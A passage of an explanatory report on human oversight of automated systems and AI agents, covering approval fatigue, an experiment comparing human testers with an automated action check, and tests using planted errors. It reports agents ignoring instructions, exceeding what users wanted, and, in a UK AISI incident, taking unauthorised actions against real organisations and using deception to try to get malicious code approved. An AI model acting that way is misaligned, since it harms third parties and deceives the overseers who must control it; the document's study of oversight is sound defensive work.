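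Practice without AI can harm real patients. Suppose a clinic does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and switches off the AI for one in ten. If AI does raise the detection rate by 8 percentage points, doctors will miss adenomas in about eight patients a year that they would have found with it. Whether the practice is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is unavailable or wrong, which the clinic would have to measure. In the benefits office, clerks can practice with almost no risk to claimants by deciding old claims whose outcomes are known.

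Operators can practise on a simulator without putting patients or passengers at risk. Bainbridge thought a primitive simulator could teach them how a process behaves, but that they would need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should also cover general ways of solving unfamiliar problems. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

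Surprise is also hard to simulate. Air France's pilots knew roughly which failures to expect in a training session, and BEA concluded that such training couldn't prepare them for being startled. In a 2013 experiment by Casner and colleagues, airline pilots responded well to emergencies presented the way they had practised them, but less reliably to unexpected ones. Instructors can at least vary the timing and combine failures. An office can do something similar by switching off its software one morning without warning the clerks, provided that this doesn't affect any claimant's payment.

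All this is expensive, and the expense doesn't fall as machines improve. Bainbridge pointed out that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the most operator training, because operators get no practice at taking over during normal work.

### Failing visibly and stopping safely

It is often better to design the system so that nobody has to take over in a hurry. Bainbridge's advice depended on how fast things go wrong and what a shutdown costs. If shutting down is simple and cheap, it should happen automatically. If the process can safely be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down. If disaster would follow within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system.

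International rules for automated lane-keeping in cars combine these approaches. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds and then begins to slow to a stop with its hazard lights on, so safety doesn't depend entirely on the driver. Stopping can also be dangerous, because a stationary car on a motorway is an obstacle, and the Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian during a manoeuvre that should have been safe.

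An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its designers have to find some other stable state. They can also make failures easier to understand. Bainbridge warned that failures are harder to notice in systems that degrade gracefully, getting slowly worse instead of collapsing, though people sometimes praise this quality. An automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault until it reaches its limit, and the operator then takes over a process that is already out of control. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", which they can still do in stages if each stage is visible. On Air France 447, the pilots could see that they had lost the autopilot but couldn't easily tell why.

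For the benefits office, a safe stop would mean holding every new refusal while continuing to pay people who already receive benefits. Switching everything off would be simpler but much more harmful, because claimants would miss their rent. When the software can't read a payslip, it should stop visibly rather than fill in an estimate that makes the file look complete.

The office would still have to process new claims by hand, and it would need enough clerks as well as skilled ones. If 500 claims arrive each day and each takes ten minutes, they take 83 hours in total, which is a day's work for about twelve clerks. An office that has cut its staff to four since buying the software can decide only 168 a day, so its queue will grow by more than 300 every day. If the software could be out of action for a week, the office needs an agreement to borrow clerks from elsewhere, or the authority to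 make provisional payments until the software is working again.

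## Supervising AI agents that act on their own

A benefits office can pause its claims software fairly easily, because the software only decides claims. If the office replaces the software with an AI agent, gives it access to case files, email and payments, and tells it to clear the overdue claims, the agent chooses the steps as well as carrying them out. The clerk in charge has to judge whether each step makes sense, but the agent may take several more before the clerk has finished reading about the first.

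Agents' logs are long even for simple tasks. Passi and Singh describe a test in which researchers asked a system of five cooperating agents which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that takes about half an hour to read. A person with a map and a list of birthplaces might have found the answer in less time.

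*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the person overseeing an agent is usually also the person using it, and has a task to finish. Every check they make on the agent delays that task.

### Before the agent starts

Some of the most useful oversight happens before the agent starts. A user can restrict which files the agent opens, cap what it spends and decide which actions need approval. The user can also explain the task in more detail so that the agent fills fewer gaps with its own assumptions, but it is hard to know how much to explain, because a user who explains everything has done much of the work themselves. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent did slightly better with a detailed prompt than with a sparse one, but the detailed prompt cost more to run.

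Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft. Many of the developers put a lot of effort into drafting plans with the agent and breaking large tasks into small pieces that they could test separately, so that they would have less to review later. One had learned not to leave an agent alone on a large project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one.

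The developers also found that agents sometimes ignored instructions, so an office that doesn't want its agent to make payments should withhold access to the payments system. This protects claimants even if the agent ignores an instruction not to pay.

### While it works

The developers rarely watched their agents work. Most at best glanced at the log, and some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was partly because the tasks were small and finished quickly, so people who give agents longer tasks may need to watch more. But noticing a mistake didn't always help. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so the developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

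Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few signs that would reveal a failure, instead of everything the agent does. A researcher in the laboratory used a graph of a walking fly's two front legs. The legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if it doesn't, the analysis has gone wrong. This check takes seconds, but it can't detect every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph would still look fine.

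The benefits office could show the clerk the share of claims the agent has refused so far. If that share jumped from 10% to 40%, the clerk would know to stop the agent, although a steady 10% wouldn't prove that the agent was refusing the right people.

### After it finishes

Checking the final result is the most common kind of oversight, and it can miss a bad method. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer was within the accepted range. The team found the mistake only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer. With another set of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

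Few people have time to review every step like this. The developers in the interviews used four shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed the output and expected problems to stand out.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these as necessary adaptations to having too much to read, not as laziness. The last is the riskiest, because people rely on the agent most where they are least able to catch its mistakes. One developer had released a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

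Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well programmers check an agent's code when they can't rely on the tests. They had 36 programmers each do six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

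They hadn't simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the required tests, but many of these checks could not have revealed the defect:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one extra check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
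| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. In one task, the code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. A programmer had to think of refunds first, which is harder for someone who didn't write the code.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the code had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive because the second group had only six people and some tasks were much harder than others.

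Better displays have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people used the agent to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts gave the wrong answer. The researchers later designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, though the study was too small to rule out a modest gain. They were also more confident when they missed an error. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

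### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts may not avoid these problems, even though each one covers a single action and appears just before it happens. An agent may need approval for dozens or hundreds of actions in a session, and people who see that many prompts may stop paying attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue. This is similar to the complacency of people who monitor reliable machines, but people answering prompts have to respond every time, so the record shows a decision for every action even if they weren't paying attention.

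Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The figure alone doesn't prove this, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of the prompts if 97% of the proposed actions were safe and useful.

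Users' settings are better evidence that people find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off. Some of those users may have been working where the agent could do little damage, so the settings don't show how many were careless either.

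### The Claude Code experiment

To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for what the testers believed was an ordinary coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

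Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, an AI model that reviews the agent's actions, and the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the check alone caught 800 commands and that people alone caught 6, from which the other figures follow:

| | Check blocked it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
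| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring each command to pass both the tester and the check would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the check would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point, but that person would have had to approve or reject every command.

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through. At their catch rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's. The most likely explanation is that some of the commands the check missed also looked harmless to the testers.

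The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would explain this decline, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the researchers chose at random when to plant the command. If testers who clicked through faster also saw more prompts, part of the decline could reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

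The experiment has other limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, and they might guard their own files more carefully. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes are harder to recognise. The experiment also measured only catches, not how often people or the check blocked safe commands. Anthropic, which sells the product, had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions.

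These limits make the exact percentages uncertain, but they probably don't account for a gap of 75 percentage points. Records of real use also favor the automated check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings and may have done different kinds of work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

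### Asking about plans instead of steps

Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts about single actions but 39% of the agent's plans. This suggests that they engage much more when asked about the agent's overall plan. They see fewer plans than action prompts, and plans are written in ordinary language and concern decisions they care about. Many users probably reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger, so the 39% does not measure how often they catch dangerous plans.

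At the benefits office, having the agent ask a clerk about its plan would also save time. Suppose the agent finds 300 overdue claims with a missing payslip and plans to refuse them all. A clerk who sees this plan can tell it to write to the claimants instead. If the agent asked about each refusal separately, a clerk who took 20 seconds over each would spend 100 minutes answering and might never notice that the rule was wrong.

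Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, which was the weakness of the developers' first shortcut. The office would still need to check the agent's work after approving the plan. Software could compare each action with the approved plan, and a clerk could review the finished refusals as a batch before any letters go out.

### How experienced users supervise

An earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, suggests that people change how they supervise Claude Code as they get used to it. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy Anthropic* summarises the figures. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who have used it about ten times. (A turn is one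 stretch of work by the agent.)

These users move from being in the loop, where they approve each action, to being on the loop, where they monitor the agent and can interrupt it. This might be a better use of their attention, because they can ignore routine commands and step in when something looks wrong. The shift could also simply result from the change of settings. Users who approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but once they turn the prompts off, they can only stop it by interrupting.

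Neither figure shows whether people interrupt at the right moments. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, also cautions that the default setting required manual approval, so some users may have changed it only to suit a preference they already had. The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that interruptions rose far less than agents' freedom did.

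The agent can do some of this work by stopping to ask questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. These pauses help when the agent is unsure, but they don't catch mistakes it makes confidently.

### Fewer prompts or better overseers

Researchers and companies largely agree that constant prompts work badly, but they draw opposite conclusions about what to do with the person.

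Anthropic has responded by asking people for approval less often. It made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The check receives the user's request and the agent's planned action but not the agent's explanations, so a plausible explanation that might persuade a person can't influence it.

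Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for an earlier version of the check. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents that Anthropic's staff were using. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Users know what they meant by a request, so they should be better at judging this if they are paying attention.

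In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant prompts but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. He would prefer to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

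Mitchell and colleagues would redesign the work around the overseer's attention. They argue that long use of agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight depends on, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Among other measures, they propose:

- having people record their own view before they see the agent's
- adding deliberate pauses before serious actions, with questions such as what assumption the approval rests on
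- letting the agent finish a unit of work and then showing all the changes together
- planting known errors, and giving overseers a break or more training if they miss them
- rotating staff, and separating the overseer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work gets approved.

Some of these have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge reviewers' performance. People may also dislike systems that make them think harder.

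They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts. The February figures partly fit the objection, since experienced users do supervise differently, but nobody has shown that those users catch more mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on signs of users' approval, so if tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could produce more output of that kind, which is harder to oversee. The loop is plausible, but they don't measure it.

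The evidence for redesign is less direct than the evidence for automated checks. Mitchell and colleagues draw mostly on research into other kinds of automation and report no trial of their measures with agents. Samir Passi also co-wrote the laboratory study and the developer interviews, so the three works are not independent. However, Anthropic's experiment compared its check with ordinary prompts, which Mitchell and colleagues also criticise. It didn't test the check against a rested reviewer looking at a finished batch of work.

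The two approaches can be combined, and Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks in their own list. The disagreement is about how much reviewers could add under better working conditions. If better-supported reviewers had caught half of the 116 commands that the check let through, the combined catch rate in the experiment would have been 94.5% instead of 89.6%. But the check had not flagged those commands, so reviewers would have had to find them among all the safe ones. Organisations therefore need another criterion for choosing what people review, such as whether the action can be undone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

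### A reviewer who stopped an agent

In July 2026, a human maintainer of a publicly used open-source project refused malicious code that an AI agent was trying to add. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The attempt to add malicious code was the most serious case, and the agent used deception to try to get the code approved.

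The maintainer probably had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. Maintainers know their own projects and have a reason to protect them. This one was reviewing a change proposed by an outsider rather than the fiftieth prompt in a session, and had no task that depended on accepting it. These conditions resemble the separate roles and batch review that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. But a single refusal can't show how often maintainers would catch such code, and AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

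Nobody at AISI was watching the agents closely enough to notice when the unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July. Staff discovered it on 28 July, after a general security system flagged unusual data leaving the network, and then stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI is now tightening its controls on internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

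## Testing whether oversight works

An organisation that relies on people to stop a machine's errors, as that open-source project relied on its maintainer, needs to know what share of the errors they would stop, and it can only find out by testing them.

Regulators may accept much weaker evidence that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of assessing the oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to check whether the overseer has had training, has heard of automation bias and has a stop button. The second is an empirical test, in which overseers supervise the system for a while and the tester measures whether they detect and correct its bad outputs.

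The checklist is easy to complete, but an office could tick every box and still have clerks who catch no errors. Testing takes people who know how to run experiments, and results from one workplace may not apply in another. Langer and colleagues suggest that organisations could add a test where the checklist gives an unclear result. But an office that did well on the checklist could then skip testing, so the benefits office should test regardless of its checklist result wherever a missed error could make somebody lose their home.

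### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. They must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and intend to reduce the risk. An office can look for evidence of each:

| Condition | Test | Sign of failure |
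|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | A clerk rejects a dummy refusal and the team leader follows it through the system | The letter goes out anyway, or a manager reverses the rejection |
| Access to the facts | An expert with plenty of time looks for a known error, using only the clerk's screen | The expert can't find it |
| Self-control | The office compares clerks' results early and late in a shift, and on quiet and busy days | Results get worse with tiredness or workload |
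| The right intentions | The office looks at its targets and at what happened to clerks who objected | Approving everything is the safest way to keep the job |

Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Managers can also create them. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change a category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above. An auditor who examined only the software would have missed this problem, because the override worked.

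Intentions are the hardest condition to observe. EDPS also reports experiments on hiring and lending decisions that the European Commission's research centre ran with 1,400 professionals. They were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. The benefits office should therefore measure separately how often clerks catch wrongful refusals, which save the office money, and wrongful payments, which cost it money.

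Even a clerk who seems to meet all four conditions may miss an error. The conditions also require only that an overseer know *enough*, so a critic can always say afterwards that anyone who missed an error didn't know enough. Counting how many known errors people catch avoids this circular reasoning.

### Planted errors

Airports also use the weapon images they insert into luggage X-rays to test screeners. In this method, called threat image projection, software adds a stored image to the X-rays of some bags, usually between 1% and 4%. Screeners press a button when they see anything suspicious, and the software immediately shows whether it added the item. If it did, the screener checks the X-ray again without the added image. If not, staff inspect the bag further.

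Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether the resulting scores reflect how well screeners catch real threats. They had four years of data from a European airport, where 728 screeners had seen 1.2 million fake threats. They also had the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the fakes. Planted errors are therefore useful for comparing people or following a team over time, but the score probably overstates how many real errors people catch.

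To run such a test, the benefits office could take old claims whose correct outcome it knows, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and mix them into the clerks' queue. The errors should be the kinds the software makes, such as misreading a payslip or ignoring a hospital stay, and should range from easy to hard to spot. The office should also plant old claims with correct recommendations, so that it can measure both false alarms and caught errors. The airport couldn't measure false alarms because its screeners also rejected bags for reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid, and the system didn't separate these rejections from mistakes.

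### Ability and readiness to object

Suppose two clerks each review 100 planted errors and 100 correct decisions:

| | Errors rejected | Correct decisions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk A | 80 | 10 |
| Clerk B | 90 | 40 |

Clerk B has the higher catch rate but also rejects far more correct decisions. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people overseeing AI. The theory distinguishes between how well a person can tell good outputs from bad ones and how readily they object.

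The theory assumes that every file gives the clerk some impression of wrongness, from faint to strong. Files with errors give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. The clerk objects whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. Ability is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations and written *d′*. Readiness depends on where the clerk sets the threshold, written *c*. If *H* is the share of errors the clerk rejects and *F* the share of correct decisions the clerk rejects, then:

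*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, which a spreadsheet does with NORM.S.INV. A *d′* of zero means the clerk can't tell errors from correct decisions at all. A positive *c* means the clerk is reluctant to object, and a negative *c* means the clerk objects readily.

For Clerk A, *d′* is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and *c* is 0.22. For Clerk B, *d′* is 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 and *c* is −0.51. Clerk A is therefore better at recognising errors, and Clerk B catches more of them only because Clerk B rejects more decisions overall. If Clerk A rejected 40% of correct decisions, as Clerk B does, Clerk A would catch about 97% of the errors.

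The two clerks need different help. If missed errors do much more harm than needless objections, the office could ask Clerk A to object more readily. Asking Clerk B to object less would reduce needless objections but let more errors through, so Clerk B needs better information, more time or more training.

Research on airport screeners shows why the distinction matters. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) questions the EU rule limiting screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. In a laboratory experiment, screeners maintained their ability for a full hour, with or without breaks, but their readiness to object shifted. A manager who recorded only catch rates could mistake this shift for a change in skill.

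The formula for *d′* assumes that impressions vary as much for correct files as for wrong ones. Buser found that in X-ray searches, impressions vary more for images with a threat, and recommends an adjusted measure called *d*ₐ. With the adjustment that suits X-ray searches, Clerk A would score 1.95 and Clerk B 1.74, so A would still lead, but by much less. Nobody knows the right adjustment for benefit claims, so the office shouldn't rely on small differences between clerks.

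### How many errors to plant

If *p* is the catch rate the office expects and *E* the margin of error it will accept, the number of planted errors it needs for 95% confidence is roughly:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

The office needs 246 planted errors to estimate a catch rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, or 62 to estimate it to within ten. If 3% of files are plants, a clerk has to review 8,200 files to meet 246 of them, which takes about eight months at 50 files a day. A team of ten could review that many files between them in three and a half weeks, but the team's average could look acceptable even if one clerk catches almost nothing.

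The office also needs to know how often clerks change correct decisions to wrong ones. Estimating a rate of about 2% to within one percentage point requires a sample of roughly 750 correct decisions.

Comparing individuals takes a lot of data too. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance, such as who got the easy images. A standard formula predicts that making a test with reliability *r* *k* times as long changes its reliability to *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so doubling the number of images would raise reliability from 0.7 to 0.82.

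A reliability of 0.7 is good enough for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 images per screener per half-year. It took 324 in the last half-year, when average scores had risen so high that screeners' scores differed little. Over 80% of screeners had seen fewer than 324 images in that period.

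If a clerk catches all *n* planted errors, the office can be 95% confident only that the clerk's true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. A clerk who catches all 30 planted errors could still be missing nearly one in ten, and the clerk would have to catch about 300 without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%. Even then, the result covers only errors like the planted ones, so catching every misread payslip doesn't show that the clerk would catch a forged tenancy agreement.

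A record with no known errors in ordinary work is even weaker evidence that oversight works, because nobody knows how many errors there were to catch. If a clerk reviews 1,000 decisions on claims and nobody complains, the clerk may have caught every error, there may have been none, or people wrongly refused may not have complained.

### When nearly every alarm is false

Many organisations now have software check an AI agent's actions and pass suspicious ones to a person. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the software flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the safe ones. In 100,000 actions, it will flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged actions, or 1.8%, are dangerous.

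A person who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right more than 98% of the time, so the share of alarms someone judges correctly is almost useless as a measure of vigilance. Reading the alarms properly would take about 170 hours at two minutes each.

Making the check more sensitive would hardly help. Even if it caught all 100 dangerous actions, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the check flagged 0.1% of safe actions instead of 5%, nearly half of its alarms would be real.

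The organisation could also run the check only on actions that nobody can undo. If 1 in 50 of those actions is dangerous, about 27% of the alarms will be real at the original settings. But a dangerous action outside this group won't raise an alarm, so the organisation has to be right about which actions it can undo.

A fair test of the person who reads the alarms has to include a realistic proportion of false ones. With the original settings, there are about 55 false alarms for every real one. Someone who does well in a test where half the alarms are real may do much worse on the job.

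### How the tests mislead

Planted errors are usually more common than real ones. The airport added fake threats to 2.9% of bags, while real bombs almost never appear. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a clerk who catches 80% of planted errors may catch less than 80% of real ones. The office can test for this by planting fewer errors for a few months and seeing whether the catch rate falls, although it will take longer to get a precise figure.

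Planted test cases can also be easier to spot than real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 fake threat images from their own airport and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener could do well on such images by learning to recognise fakes instead of weapons. The problem was mostly avoidable, because it affected 65% of the images where the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those where it had placed the threat in a bag. At the benefits office, a forged payslip in the wrong typeface would have the same fault. After a test, the office could ask clerks which files they thought were plants.

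People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. The airport's screeners knew that the fake images measured their performance, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores. Buser and colleagues warn that the feedback can even do harm, because screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they learn that the software hasn't added a fake image to it. This is one reason for airports to keep doing covert tests.

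The office can reduce these problems by studying errors it didn't plant. An experienced colleague could reassess a random sample of approved claims without seeing the original decisions. But if the software gets 1% of claims wrong, a sample of 500 would include only about five errors. EDPS points out that sampling also finds errors after they may have done harm, and doesn't help people whose cases aren't in the sample. EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

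Many organisations skip these tests and look at how often people override the machine. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. As with the HART software in Durham, that figure alone doesn't prove that the officers were deferring to the system.

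A higher override rate isn't necessarily better. The clerk who corrected 12 of the software's 40 errors and made 19 correct decisions wrong overrode it on 31 claims in 1,000. Because that is close to the software's error rate of 4%, a manager might think the clerk was doing an excellent job, even though most of the overrides were mistakes. To judge the overrides, the office needs colleagues to decide some of those claims without knowing what the clerk or the software chose.

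Planted errors work only where there is an agreed right answer, such as a claimant's income. The office should separately report results for judgements, such as whether two former partners live as a couple. Otherwise, a high score on arithmetic may give a false impression of how well clerks check everything else.

### Near misses and ordinary records

A near miss is an error that could have done harm but didn't, either because somebody stopped it or by luck. Suppose a clerk approves a wrongful refusal, then happens to recognise the claimant's name an hour later and pulls the letter from the post tray. The office's records would show one corrected decision, even though the planned check failed and chance prevented the harm.

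Near-miss reports can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. A useful report covers what the machine did, what evidence was available, who or what stopped the error, and whether it would probably be stopped again. The office can then plant the same error to see whether other clerks catch it.

Clerks won't report their own mistakes if they expect punishment. The EDPS recommends investigating how the work was arranged before blaming the person, for instance by asking why the system produced more alerts than anyone could handle, and not just why the controller missed one. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because it can rise when clerks make more mistakes or when they become more willing to admit them.

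Ordinary logs can also show that checking has become nominal, though most of the signs have possible innocent explanations:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks approve files within seconds | The files are simple | See whether clerks slow down for complicated ones |
| Clerks don't open the payslip | The screen already shows the figure | Plant a payslip that contradicts the screen |
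| Clerks almost never override the software | The software is very accurate | Have colleagues decide a sample afresh |
| Overrides don't increase after a faulty update | The fault affects few claims | Find the affected claims and count how many the clerks stopped |
| Clerks give the same reason for hundreds of decisions | The claims are alike | Compare the reason with the evidence in the files |

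A log can prove that a check didn't happen, but not that it did. A clerk who never opened the payslip can't have read it, but one who had it open for three minutes may have been on the phone.

The office should also look at what it rewards. EDPS reports that many employees on Australia's Robodebt scheme processed debt notices without properly reviewing them, partly because their targets favoured volume over accuracy. A manager who monitored only those targets would have mistaken the lack of checking for good performance.

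### After a failed test

If clerks miss too many planted errors, the office should first find out why. Gaube and colleagues break monitoring into having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly, and intervention into being able to act and having a practical action available. The office can go through the missed errors with the clerks and see where each one failed:

- If the evidence wasn't on the screen, the office needs to change the screen.
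- If the evidence was there but clerks didn't look at it, they may need fewer files or a clearer display.
- If they looked but misjudged it, they may need training or a clearer standard.
- If they recognised the error and approved the decision anyway, the office should look at its targets and managers.

It should then test again with different errors, because clerks will remember the old ones.

Suppose the test shows that the clerks' review raises the number of errors in 1,000 claims from 40 to 47, as in the earlier example. The office then halves each clerk's workload and puts the payslip next to the figure the software took from it. If clerks now correct 60% of errors instead of 30%, and spoil 1% of correct decisions instead of 2%, the claims will contain about 26 errors after review, and the review is worth keeping.

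The office should consider removing the check if redesign doesn't help, or if nobody could do the job because the time is too short or the evidence doesn't exist. But the software then has to be safe enough to work without the check, and the clerks' failing a test isn't evidence that it is. If the software does unacceptable harm by itself, the office should restrict it to simpler claims or stop using it. The office also has to keep any human involvement that the law requires, and a person to hear complaints.

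Removing the check needn't be permanent. Experienced clerks should continue to decide a random sample of claims from scratch, because an update or a change in the kinds of claims the office receives could make the software less accurate. If the software's error rate rose above the break-even point of about 6%, even the original review would be worth restoring.
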